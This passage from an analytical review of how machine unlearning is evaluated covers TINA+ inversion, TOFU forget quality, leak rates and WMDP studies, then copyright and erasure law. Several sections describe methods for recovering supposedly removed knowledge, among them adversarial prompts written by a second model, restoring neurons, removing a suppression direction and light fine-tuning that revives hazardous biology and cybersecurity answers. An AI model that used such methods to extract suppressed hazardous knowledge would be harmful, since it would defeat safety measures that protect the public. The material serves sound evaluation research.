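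The chosen direction can also be wrong. A simpler test leaves out the SAE and adds the average difference between activations for the two kinds of prompt. It recovered the style in 9 of the 14 combinations of method and painter tested for Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, where the SAE features had recovered none. Van Gogh's style returned in 65% of UCE's images and Kirchner's in 41% of MACE's.

With ESD-u, the simpler test produced Monet's style in 88% of images, almost twice the original model's rate. It probably exaggerated whatever features the classifier uses to recognise Monet. The images had his brushwork but not the requested composition. This would be a serious failure if the target were an object, but it is less serious for a style because brushwork is a large part of what unlearning was meant to remove.

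Monet's style also did not return in tests with much more help, including a learned embedding and a search for adversarial prompts. With only those tests and the SAE features, Shi and colleagues would have had no sign that the style could return. No single test was reliably the strongest. For Van Gogh, an embedding learned from 25 pictures brought the style back in every test image from ESD-x, while the SAE features did so in at most 12%.

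### Finding a starting noise for a given picture

A deterministic sampler can also run backwards, from a picture to the starting noise that would produce it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, used this to test unlearned models without any text. They search for the starting noise that matches a picture in the target style, then have the unlearned model generate an image from that noise with an empty prompt. The test succeeds if a classifier finds the style in the generated image.

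Let $z_0$ be the compressed picture and $z_T$ the starting noise. Each backward step should satisfy

$$z_t=a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon(z_t,t)$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend only on the noise schedule and $\epsilon$ is the unlearned model's noise prediction for an empty prompt. The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides. The usual shortcut is to use the prediction for $z_{t-1}$ instead, but without a prompt the small errors build up until the model no longer redraws the picture accurately. TINA, the first version of the method, starts from the shortcut and then adjusts $z_t$ repeatedly until the two sides nearly agree.

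Van Gogh is the only style in the study. The target pictures came from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a classifier trained on WikiArt classified the results. The table compares TINA+ with UnlearnDiffAtk, the adversarial prompt search that Zhang and colleagues also used. Three of the unlearning methods have not been described above. Forget-Me-Not weakens the model's attention to the target, SPM adds a small adapter, and AdvUnlearn trains the model to withstand adversarial prompts.

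| Unlearning method | Adversarial prompt | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 32% | 60% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 56% | 70% |
| Concept Ablation | 77% | 72% |
| MACE | 56% | 72% |
| SPM | 88% | 74% |
| RECE | 64% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2% | 68% |
| STEREO | 0% | 46% |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO blocked almost every adversarial prompt, but TINA+ still got models treated with them to reproduce Van Gogh's style in 68% and 46% of cases, respectively. Xiang and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods cut the link between text and image but leave the visual knowledge in place. That conclusion holds only if the images come from the model's knowledge and not from the starting noise.

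### A network that has learned nothing

Xiang and colleagues checked this with an untrained U-Net, whose random weights contained no information about Van Gogh's style. The table shows how often each version of the test still "recovered" the target from it.

| Test | Van Gogh | Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with a noisy start | 28% | 60% |
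| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

The original TINA found Van Gogh's style in an untrained network 60% of the time, the same rate that TINA+ reports for ESD. A success with the original TINA therefore can't show that a model kept any knowledge of the style. Shi and colleagues also ran it on a model that had unlearned Van Gogh with ESD-x, and it succeeded in 75% of cases. They rightly label it an oracle, because it receives the exact picture it is supposed to recover.

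An extreme case shows how an untrained network can pass. Suppose that a network always predicts zero noise. Each backward step then only shrinks the picture a little, and the final "noise" is

$$z_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,z_0$$

With Stable Diffusion's usual settings, the supposed starting noise is a copy of the picture at about 7% of its strength, with no noise in it. Drawing forwards reverses the shrinking exactly and returns the original picture without any contribution from the network. A random network's predictions are less simple, but Xiang and colleagues saw similar shrinking with theirs, as the numbers in $z_t$ became much too small along the way.

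Their correction uses this symptom. If $D$ is the number of values in the compressed picture, then adding ordinary noise to $z_0$ gives a $z_t$ whose squared values add up, on average, to

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

TINA+ adds a penalty when the actual sum falls more than ten standard deviations below $m_t$. For a 512-pixel picture, $D$ is 16,384, and one standard deviation is about 181 near the end of the path, so the sum can fall about 11% short there before the penalty starts. TINA+ also skips the first tenth of the backward steps by mixing real random noise into the picture. Adding this noise alone reduced false successes on Van Gogh from 60% to 28%, and the penalty removed the rest.

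### How far the correction goes

The zeros show that TINA+ no longer succeeds on a network that has learned nothing. But the penalty targets the symptom that Xiang and colleagues had seen in random networks, so passing this control was the minimum to expect. The penalty also checks only the overall size of $z_t$. A starting point could have the right size and still contain a faint copy of the picture under enough noise. Xiang and colleagues call the check weak and don't require $z_t$ to look like random noise in any other way.

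A more serious gap is that Xiang and colleagues did not test a retain-only model, which, unlike an untrained network, has learned everything except Van Gogh. People can use ordinary inversion to edit their own photographs, which the generator has never seen, because a model that has learned about pictures in general can redraw many new ones. A retain-only model might redraw a Van Gogh in the same way, with no knowledge of his style beyond what the starting noise supplies.

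The results leave this possibility open. Six of the eight unlearning methods have TINA+ rates between 68% and 74%, although their rates with adversarial prompts range from 2% to 88%. All six models may have kept the style about equally well, or TINA+ may mostly measure how well a model can redraw pictures of any kind, an ability these methods leave largely intact. STEREO's lower rate fits both explanations, since STEREO resists other recovery tests but also does a lot of damage to other concepts.

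The art-free generator would be a good control here, because inversion starts from a complete picture, which the generator's own compression network can encode. As with inpainting, pictures in an invented style would be an easier control.

Xiang and colleagues also looked for supporting evidence in the unlearned models' activations. For four kinds of object, the starting noises looked alike, but the activations they produced formed a separate cluster for each object. The researchers took this as a sign that knowledge of the objects remained. However, each object had its own unlearned model, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the four networks. The noises also led to pictures of different things, and any working network would probably respond differently to a half-finished church than to a half-finished parachute.

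### Forgotten styles that return

Further training can bring back a removed style even when nobody is trying to recover it. Zhang and colleagues removed six UnlearnCanvas styles from the same model, one at a time. After each removal, they measured the unlearning accuracy (UA) of every style removed earlier. Retain accuracy in the table is the average accuracy for other styles and objects.

| Method | UA of first style, after one removal | UA of first style, after six | Retain accuracy, after one | Retain accuracy, after six |
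|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100% | 75% | 77.46% | 12.95% |
| SalUn | 84% | 64% | 85.43% | 60.19% |
| UCE | 93% | 98% | 81.42% | 11.31% |

ESD initially removed the first style completely, but the style later reappeared in a quarter of the images. Unlearning accuracy for the second style similarly fell from 100% to 79%, while accuracy for the later styles stayed at 98% or above. Zhang and colleagues call the return of erased styles a rebound and take it as evidence that the model had kept the knowledge.

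ESD's rebound is useful evidence because the method trains on names, without pictures, so the five later removals gave the model no examples of the first style. But by then the model could hardly draw anything correctly, and a classifier has to label even a ruined picture. If Zhang and colleagues removed the styles in the order of the published list, the first was Abstractionism, and some of the apparent rebound could come from ruined pictures that happened to look abstract. This explanation is less plausible for Byzantine, the second style on the list.

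SalUn's model still drew most other things correctly after six removals, so ruined pictures are a less likely explanation for the drop from 84% to 64%. But SalUn also trains on images of what the model should still be able to draw. If those images included the first style in later rounds, the training would have taught it to the model again. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they left out styles they had already removed.

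UCE showed no rebound because the model had lost the ability to produce nearly everything, including the first style, so the result is not a sign of thorough removal. Its retain accuracy fell to 29.38% after the second request and to 11.31% by the sixth. Forget-Me-Not had a similar result, with a UA of 99% for the first style and a retain accuracy of 8.76%.

The study had no retain-only control, meaning a model trained without the first style and then put through the same five later removals. A tester could count how often the classifier labels this model's pictures as that style. The count would include any false alarms caused by ruined pictures. With SalUn, it would also show how much of the style the model had learned from the later training images.

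### Training a style back in

Other tests deliberately try to restore the target. In *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), Liu and Zhang reverse the direction of the unlearning or train the model on a few examples. Shi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that light further training can restore what a method had removed.

In a related test, Shi and colleagues took a model that had unlearned Van Gogh with ESD-x and trained its attention layers for 200 steps, with the original model as a guide. The classifier then found Van Gogh's style in all 16 test images, compared with 62% of the original model's images for the same prompts. The training therefore made the style stronger than in the original model, or at least easier for the classifier to recognise. Since the original model supplied the direction of every update, the result can't show how much of the style the unlearned model still had.

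Training on examples has the same weakness, as the art-free generator's imitations showed. Learning speed is better evidence, and a tester could express it as a single number. If an unlearned model needs $n_u$ steps to reach a given level of imitation and a retain-only model needs $n_r$ steps on the same pictures, the share of training saved is

$$1-\frac{n_u}{n_r}$$

A value near zero would mean that the unlearned model had no head start, at least for that kind of training, and a value near one would mean that it had kept almost everything it needed. Shi and colleagues report only the result after 200 steps and trained no retain-only model for comparison, so their test gives no value for $n_u$ or $n_r$.

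## The same gap in language models

It is easier to test whether a model has forgotten a fact than a style. A question about a fact usually has one right answer, and a language model assigns an exact probability to any given answer. Testers can also invent facts that no earlier training could have included. Even with these advantages, a language model that scores well on unlearning tests often keeps much of the knowledge it was supposed to forget.

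### Invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues published TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), the benchmark with the florist and the game developer, in 2024. It contains 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors, 20 for each. A tester trains a language model on the whole set and then makes it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The tester trains the retain-only model only on the other authors, starting from an ordinary pretrained model. Because the forgotten authors are fictitious, that pretrained model can't already contain information about them, a guarantee that the retain-only models for Van Gogh lacked.

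TOFU scores forgetting with a measure called forget quality. For a question $q$, let $\tilde a$ be a reworded version of the correct answer, $\mathcal A$ a set of wrong answers, and $|a|$ the number of tokens in an answer. The truth ratio is

$$R(q)=\frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{\hat a\in\mathcal A}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents average over tokens, so length alone doesn't make an answer look improbable. If a model assigns a probability of 0.8 per token to the correct answer and 0.2 to the wrong ones, the ratio is 0.25. A model with no information about the author assigns all the answers about the same probability per token, so its ratio is near 1.

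The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios for the forgotten questions with those of the retain-only model. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 is best. Some papers give its base-10 logarithm instead, which makes 0 the best score.

A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, and a test with few questions can miss a large one. With two forgotten authors, the test uses 40 questions. If the largest gap between the two distributions were 12 questions out of 40, the p-value would be 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance.

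Cho and colleagues found a more direct failure when they used gradient ascent to remove knowledge of two authors from Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. The logarithm of forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet when they asked what one author's parents did, the model still answered, word for word, that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. The score uses the probability of a reworded answer, which had fallen to about the retain-only model's level, while the original wording was still very likely.

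They take this as a case of false confidence, which is only partly right. The example shows that the score can improve greatly without any forgetting on some questions. But this model would still have failed the test, because a logarithm of −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.000009, a clear difference from the retain-only model.

### Guesses, gibberish and refusals

FADE, the two-way distance between an unlearned model and a retain-only model, is simpler to calculate for language than for images, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Cho and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question and tested five unlearning methods. None brought FADE close to the baseline, which is the distance between two retain-only models. Gradient ascent moved the model further from the retain-only model the longer it ran.

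One question was about the profession of the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, another invented author. A retain-only model's guesses were plausible, with probabilities of about 30% for "a professional videographer", 15% for "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" and 9% for "a professional massage therapist". After unlearning with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the probability of the videographer answer was below one in a million, and it was even lower with the other four methods.

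The unlearned models produced very different text. Gradient ascent left a model that repeated the word "narratives", and Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) left one that rambled about hairdressers and electricians. Inverted Hinge Loss had almost the best possible forget quality after removing 20 authors and preserved the model's other knowledge well, but the resulting model answered this question by repeating "the". The DPO model sometimes replied that its understanding didn't cover the subject and sometimes guessed that the father was a civil engineer.

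This is close to the result for styles, where retain-only models drew a wrong but definite style and unlearned models drew plain pictures. However, the retain-only language models agreed with each other less than Cho and colleagues suggest. The dermatologist in Taipei was a likely answer in all three, but the videographer answer had a probability of 30% in one, 6% in another and 0.2% in the third.

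A large FADE score doesn't show that a language model kept the facts, just as it doesn't show that an image generator kept a style. A refusal reveals nothing about the father, and neither does a page of "narratives". Even the civil engineer answer, a reasonable guess, counts heavily against the model, partly because the retain-only model would have worded the sentence differently.

The likelihoods for broken models also look unreliable. The gradient ascent model gave the same output in all 100 attempts, which contradicts the listed probability of around $e^{-100}$ for that output.

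### Leaks after a high score

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether a good forget quality protects the facts from someone who tries to extract them. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presented the work to a wider audience in November.

The tests covered four methods that change the weights of a small Llama model. NPO lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten relative to a reference model, and SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO. AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers. RMU redirects the network's internal signals when the material to be forgotten comes up.

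A second language model then wrote adversarial prompts for the 40 questions about two forgotten authors and revised the prompts that failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. The table gives the average leak rate over eight kinds of prompt.

| Method | Forget quality | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not reported | 87.5% |
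| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

The three methods with a forget quality above 0.9 leaked in about three quarters of cases, only 12 to 15 percentage points less than the model that had unlearned nothing. RMU's lower score is hardly a clear warning, because with 40 questions a p-value of 0.919 corresponds to a largest gap of 5 questions between the two distributions, and 0.765 to a gap of 6.

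The study doesn't give a leak rate for a retain-only model, and some of the questions are easy to guess. In Gupta and colleagues' example of a leak, the SimNPO model correctly answered that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The surname means "the Kuwaiti", so a model not trained on any facts about him might well have given the same answer. Other leaks are much harder to explain as guesses. For example, the AltPO model named the French literary prize he had supposedly won, in the exact words of the training answer.

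If $L_o$, $L_u$ and $L_r$ are the leak rates of the original, unlearned and retain-only models, a rough estimate of the share of the knowledge that survived is

$$\frac{L_u-L_r}{L_o-L_r}$$

For NPO, this is 83% if a retain-only model never scores above the threshold, 61% if it does so half the time, and 16% if it does so 70% of the time.

The retain-only rate could be fairly high, because the judge also gives high leak scores to wrong answers that are phrased like the correct one. In one case, the SimNPO model answered that Al-Kuwaiti's father was an architect and his mother a journalist. This is the kind of plausible guess a retain-only model makes, and it received a leak score of 0.739. It shares 11 of the correct answer's 14 words, in the same order. The judge's scores correlate strongly (0.924) with a measure of word overlap, but this is little reassurance, because both can be high when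 an answer matches the correct one in sentence pattern but not in fact.

One of the researchers checked ten responses without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven. Two of the disagreements were wrong answers that the judge had counted as leaks, and the third was a real leak that the judge had missed. Ten hand-picked cases can't correct the percentages, but they make it likely that some of the leaks counted after repeated revision of failed prompts were the judge's errors.

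Only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) to plain questions in seven other languages overlapped enough with the correct answer to count as recovered knowledge. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the original model would have passed this test, so the low rate may partly reflect questions that even the original couldn't answer in those languages.

### Whole answers instead of letters

Other studies try to remove hazardous knowledge and measure the result with WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The usual score is how often the model picks the right letter from A to D. Random guessing scores about 25%, so a fall to that level looks like complete forgetting.

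In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested public models that had unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), changing a few dozen of 460,000 neurons restored the hacking knowledge.

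Some of the 23 models scored close to chance (25%) when they had to choose a letter. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. A letter score near chance therefore didn't mean that the model had stopped giving the right answer the highest probability.

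Some of that preference may have nothing to do with cybersecurity. Test writers often word the correct option more carefully than the wrong ones, and a model can use this difference to choose correctly without knowing the subject. Looking only at questions that the original model got right makes the problem worse, because those questions are more likely to contain such clues. Testing a model trained without the cybersecurity material would show how many questions can be answered from wording alone. But if the knowledge came from pretraining, building such a model requires filtering the data and retraining from scratch.

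The tests inside the network are harder to explain away. Each neuron in these models adds a fixed vector to the network's running signal, scaled by the neuron's activity. One model has about 460,000 neurons. In several models, restoring only a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning moved some of the suppressed answers back to first place.

Restoring neurons adds information from the original model, much as SAE-Audit's added features did. But a few dozen neurons are probably too few to hold many answers. In the companion study on individual neurons, removing a single fact took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. This is only a rough guide, because a neuron can contribute to more than one fact, but it suggests that most of the recovered knowledge was still in the unlearned model.

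Two of the unlearning methods, CUT and K-FADE (unrelated to the FADE measure), shift the network's internal signals in one direction when a cybersecurity question comes up. In an even better test, the researchers removed that single direction, and the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first rose from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%. Because the shift is common to all the questions, removing it can't add information about which answer is right for each.

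凤凰网 describes two ways the methods hid the knowledge. Some methods, including those with the most convincing letter scores, made cybersecurity text a trigger that scrambled the network's calculations. Others, including gradient ascent and NPO, let the answer form in the middle of the network and then suppressed it near the output.

### When a recovery is not a recovery

Some evidence also suggests that recovery tests overstate how much knowledge remains. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods with altered prompts, using WMDP's biology questions. The prompts recovered much knowledge only with ELM, where accuracy rose from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. Accuracy barely changed for RMU and several other methods. Jang and colleagues argue that many earlier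 recoveries reflected changes in how the models formatted their answers rather than recovered knowledge.

Jang and colleagues also looked at the probabilities the model gave to the four answer letters, and these agreed closely with the answers it chose. Shone and Dunlap ranked the full answers instead, so their test could detect knowledge that Jang and colleagues' test could not.

RMU can pass one test of unlearning and fail another. Jang and colleagues trained small classifiers to read the correct answer from the network's internal signals and found nothing useful after RMU. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a 2024 study, had already found that the method works mostly by flooding those signals with junk when a hazardous subject comes up. Removing the junk restored much, but not all, of the knowledge. The classifiers probably failed because the junk hid the answer from them too.

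A 2026 replication with a newer Llama model reached a similar result. Removing the direction that separated the original model's internal signals from the RMU model's raised accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9%, recovering 57% of the accuracy lost to unlearning. The replicator then read the explanations the models wrote for answers that had changed. Only 40% of these explanations supported the correct answer with RMU and 47% with a related method. The rest contradicted the chosen answer or gave no support for it.

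For questions that the same models had answered correctly all along, the explanations held up in 63% and 60% of cases. Unlearning had damaged the models' ability to explain even what they knew. Compared with this baseline, the recovered answers were worse, but by much less than 40% alone suggests. The samples were also small.

A more basic objection is that a recovery test can add the very knowledge it is meant to detect to the model. Feng, one of TOFU's creators, argued this with other colleagues in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025). If a tester trains the model on material related to the forgotten facts, the model may learn them again during the test, just as an image generator can learn a style from the paintings a tester supplies.

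Deeb and Roger test whether a language model keeps facts after unlearning. They retrain the model on some of the removed facts, then test it on others that can't be guessed from them. Any improvement on the second group must therefore come from knowledge the model had kept. According to 凤凰网, accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

The other way is to train the model on unrelated material. In the 2026 replication, training on school mathematics problems raised the RMU model's biology accuracy from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%. The mathematics problems don't contain the missing biology, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, so it had not just become more capable overall. The result was less clear for a method called GradDiff, whose biology score rose by 28 points while its general knowledge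 score rose by 30, because the training may just have repaired general damage to the model.

The mathematics test would be easy to adapt to images. A tester could take a generator that has unlearned Van Gogh's style, train it on ordinary photographs, and check whether the style returns. ESD's rebound in UnlearnCanvas is the closest result, but the model was already badly damaged by then.

Deeb and Roger's method would be much harder to adapt because it needs facts that are independent of each other, so that learning where one author was born doesn't help a model guess who another author's parents were. A style can't be split this way, because a few paintings show the palette and brushwork that all the others share. A tester therefore can't teach a model half of Van Gogh's style and examine it on the rest.

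### A writer's facts and a writer's prose

None of these experiments tests whether a language model can still write like a particular author. TOFU comes closest, with a question about the characteristics of Al-Kuwaiti's writing. The correct answer mentions lyrical prose, intricate plots and vividly drawn characters. A model could lose the ability to repeat that list but still write lyrically, or vice versa. TOFU can't test the prose itself because the books don't exist.

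The results for facts make it plausible that a method could block an author's name but leave the model able to write in that author's style. They can't measure how often this happens, because a writing style has no single correct answer to rank or match word for word.

Tests of whether a language model has unlearned an author's style would be especially hard to interpret if the prompt included the author's writing. Given a page of it, a capable model may continue in the same voice even if it never trained on that author. Inpainting tests of image generators have the same weakness, because the visible part of the image shows the style. Prompts that give only a name or a short description would be better tests of what the model had kept.

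A tester could avoid some of these difficulties by inventing a prose style. A program or a writer could rewrite several hundred ordinary texts with a fixed set of habits, such as long opening clauses and certain favorite comparisons, and attach a made-up author's name to them. A model trained on these texts could then unlearn the name. The retain-only model would certainly never have seen the style under that name, as with TOFU's fictitious authors, though the separate habits would occur in much other writing.

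## The case for functional evaluation and the objections to it

Both language models and image generators can pass a test of forgetting and keep much of what they were supposed to forget. Functional evaluation is the proposed remedy. It means testing what a model does across many inputs and conditions, instead of scoring only its answers to prompts that name the target. The argument for it runs as follows:

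1. People want a model to unlearn a style because of what the model should no longer be able to do.
2. Unlearning accuracy (UA) samples one narrow part of what the model does, its response to prompts that name the style.
3. Developers choose and adjust their methods to score well on that part.
4. A high UA is therefore weak evidence that the model can no longer produce the style.

UA by definition samples only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, whatever the purpose of the evaluation. A small sample can represent the whole if nobody has treated the sampled part differently from the rest, as with a few millilitres of blood. Many unlearning methods do treat it differently, because they train on the artist's name, which is also what UA tests.

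Tuning methods to raise their unlearning accuracy (UA) makes a high score weaker evidence that a model has lost the ability to produce a style. In a hypothetical example, 20% of unlearning methods remove that ability, and 95% of those have a UA above 95%. If only 20% of the other methods score that high, a high-scoring method has a 54% chance of having removed the ability. If developers tune the other methods until 70% of them score that high, the chance falls to 25%, only slightly above the 20% for all methods. The seven methods that Lu and colleagues tested all had a UA above 95%, but their results in recovery tests differed widely.

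Cho and colleagues hypothesize that metrics of this kind reward methods for hiding knowledge. But ESD and UCE came out before UnlearnCanvas, so nobody can have tuned the original versions to its score. Their inventors may have found it easier to change what the model generates for a style's name than to find and remove the style itself.

What people want from unlearning depends most on their purpose. In a 2025 NeurIPS position paper, Bogen and colleagues separate two goals that researchers often treat as one: removing the influence of training data from a model, and suppressing unwanted content in its outputs. Someone whose photographs a company used without permission may want their influence removed, while an artist may care only about keeping imitations out of the outputs because they are losing commissions to them.

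### Copyright and style

Copyright law gives little guidance on how thoroughly a company must remove a style. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (July 2024), copyright protects the expression in particular works but not style as a separate element. The Office adds that an artist's style is usually hard to define apart from those works. A generated picture can still infringe if it copies protected elements of one painting.

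The Office took the harm seriously. An anonymous artist had told it that in November 2023 the top Google result for Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation. McKernan is the illustrator whose style Pham and colleagues used in their tests. The Office pointed to other remedies, including federal rules against passing off and, in some states, a person's right to control commercial use of their identity. It did not recommend a new right to protect style, but it did not rule out reconsidering.

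Whether a company may lawfully train on an artist's work is a separate question. The U.S. Copyright Office's later volume, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, says that stylistic imitation "may impact the creator's market" even when no output closely resembles a particular work. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, a law firm's summary, points out that this idea appeared in neither the Copyright Act nor controlling case law. The Office's volume also warns that large numbers of pictures in the style of a Japanese animation studio could undermine the studio's licensing. If courts accept such reasoning, imitation could weaken a company's defence for its training, though the style itself would still not be anyone's property.

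British copyright law similarly covers the fixed expression of a work and not its stylistic characteristics, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* of March 2026. In the same month, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) described this as a gap that leaves artists exposed, although one witness, Dr Guadamuz, warned that copyright in style would come close to a monopoly on artistic techniques. The committee wanted new protection against harmful outputs "in the style of" an artist, as the law firm Wiggin explains in its commentary, also titled *AI, copyright and the creative industries*.

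By September, the UK government had promised to consult on digital replicas (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas*). Digital replicas imitate a person's voice or likeness, so a new law on them might not cover a painter's style. Covering style would require a legal definition of it, a problem that Clifford Chance's *Minding your personal business* (2026) leaves open.

A company that removes a style may therefore be following its own policy or a contract. OpenAI, for example, designed its image generator DALL·E 3 to decline requests for the style of a living artist. Without a legal standard, the people involved have to decide for themselves when a style counts as forgotten.

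### Hosted services and downloadable weights

An artist who wants to end imitations from a hosted service, where users reach the model only through a company's website, mainly needs the model to stop producing the style when a prompt names the artist. UA measures much of this if the tester runs it on the whole service, including its filters. The tester should also try descriptions of the style and, if the service accepts pictures, uploads of the artist's work. Users of such a service usually can't search for an embedding or retrain the weights, so a model that fails tests using those methods may still satisfy the artist. But users can make many images, so the tester should also measure how often at least one of, say, 30 attempts reproduces the style.

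The service as a whole will probably keep some knowledge of the style, which isn't a failure for this artist. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter has to recognise what it blocks, and that developers may have to train it on examples.

A company that publishes its weights gives up this control, because anyone who downloads them can leave out the filter. The evaluation should then test whether the model has lost the ability to produce the style, by prompting it with descriptions of the style, searching for embeddings that reproduce it, and training the model further. Still, no publisher can promise that the model will never produce the style, since users can train it on the artist's paintings. A more reasonable promise is that getting the style from this model is no easier than getting it from one that never learned it.

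Publishers of weights also face the copyright question of whether a model contains copies of protected works, which has little to do with style. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court accepted that a model could be an infringing copy if it contained such copies, but found that the model in that case did not. According to the UK government, the judge also held that making a model available for download could count as importing it, while serving it remotely would not. The ruling was under appeal in March 2026. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German court found that a language model did retain copies of song lyrics. To answer this kind of claim, a tester has to look for reproductions of particular works, which a test for style might miss.

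### Erasure requests and company claims

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. That right fits photographs of a person better than it fits an artistic style. Machine learning researchers often assume that it also covers models trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues stress that this is still disputed.

If the person objects to the use of their data in training, "forgotten" should mean that the model is equivalent to one retrained without the data. Records showing that the company retrained without it are better evidence of this than any test of outputs. FADE could reveal a difference from a retain-only model, but a low score wouldn't prove that the data had no influence. The company must also decide whether to remove pictures such as family photographs or scenes with the person in the background. Some laws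 leave little time for this. California's, for example, gives businesses at most about three months to answer a request.

A person who objects to what the model reveals needs suppression instead. In 2019, the EU's highest court required Google to keep certain results out of searches in member states but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. Retraining might not help this person, because a model could infer someone's health from data about similar people and details in the prompt, even if that person's records were never in its training data. If the removal request is itself sensitive, the tester should also check that the model's response to the name doesn't reveal the removal, a problem Cho and colleagues describe as the Streisand effect.

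A regulator checking a company's claim has to establish what the company is claiming. Records and a comparison with a retrained model can test "we trained without your work." Testing "our model can't imitate you" requires recovery tests, while testing "our service won't imitate you on request" requires UA and some descriptive prompts. Companies can easily blur these claims. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) quotes Chris Castle of MusicTechPolicy, who warns creators that a promise to remove works from future training doesn't prove that an existing model has forgotten them.

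The regulator should choose the evaluator and keep some prompts secret, so that the company can't tune its model to them. No regulator in Britain has this job for copyright, so a court or a hired auditor would have to do it.

Copies or derivatives of an artist's work may remain in the training data after the work itself is removed, so a model trained without it may still draw a similar picture. Bogen and colleagues therefore call it tempting but incorrect to conclude from such a picture that the work was not the cause, as a company might in court. A changed picture doesn't prove that the missing work made the difference either, because two models trained on the same data can respond quite differently to the same prompt. Training several models without the work would at least show how much the pictures vary by chance.

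### When suppression is enough

Some critics would say that functional evaluation sets too high a standard because most people only need control over outputs. Bogen and colleagues come close to this view. They think that suppression is often what interested parties care about, and that policy-minded researchers should perhaps concentrate on it. They also expect that reasonable but imperfect efforts may satisfy some legal requirements. A filter does not change the model's weights, and a company can update it quickly when someone finds a gap. If no outsider can access the weights, it is hard to say whom the knowledge in them harms.

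For a hosted service, this objection is a good reason not to demand loss of ability, but it is a poor defence of using UA alone. A filter that blocks "Van Gogh" but allows a description of his brushwork has not suppressed his style, and detecting this requires prompts that omit his name. The objection also no longer holds if the company later publishes the weights or lets customers train the model.

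### References, budgets and controls

Retain-only models often take too much compute to train. Cho and colleagues themselves call direct comparison with retraining expensive and often impractical. If each model took 150,000 GPU-hours, about as much as an early version of Stable Diffusion, separate models for 100 artists would take 15 million GPU-hours, or 45 million with three random seeds per artist.

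Small-scale reference models take less compute to train. A researcher could invent a style and a name for it, then teach it to a pretrained generator together with other new styles. Repeating that short training without the invented style gives a retain-only model whose starting weights certainly never contained it. Comparing an unlearned model with this one shows how well the unlearning method works, but not whether a particular commercial model has forgotten Van Gogh. A style learned from a few hundred pictures at the end of training may be much easier to remove than one learned from about 213,000 pictures seen throughout training.

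For the commercial model, the tester could avoid full retraining by using, as a matched control, a painter whose work appeared after the company collected its training data. The tester then runs the same recovery test for Van Gogh and the new painter on the unlearned model. If an embedding search with 20 paintings reproduces the new painter's style in 50% of images and Van Gogh's in 55%, the paintings supplied to the search probably explain most of the Van Gogh result. The tester should use several new painters, because some styles are easier to learn than others and a new painter's style may resemble work in the training data.

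Recovery tests also have no natural stopping point. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Monet's style came back only after several other attempts had failed. A developer whose model passes ten tests can't rule out failure on an eleventh, and a test that supplies enough of the style will get almost any working model to produce it. If unlearning had to withstand every such test, nobody could show that it had worked.

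Bogen and colleagues attribute part of this difficulty to the flexibility of general-purpose technology. They cite Ed Felten's "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer", the idea that one can build a machine that does everything except one forbidden thing.

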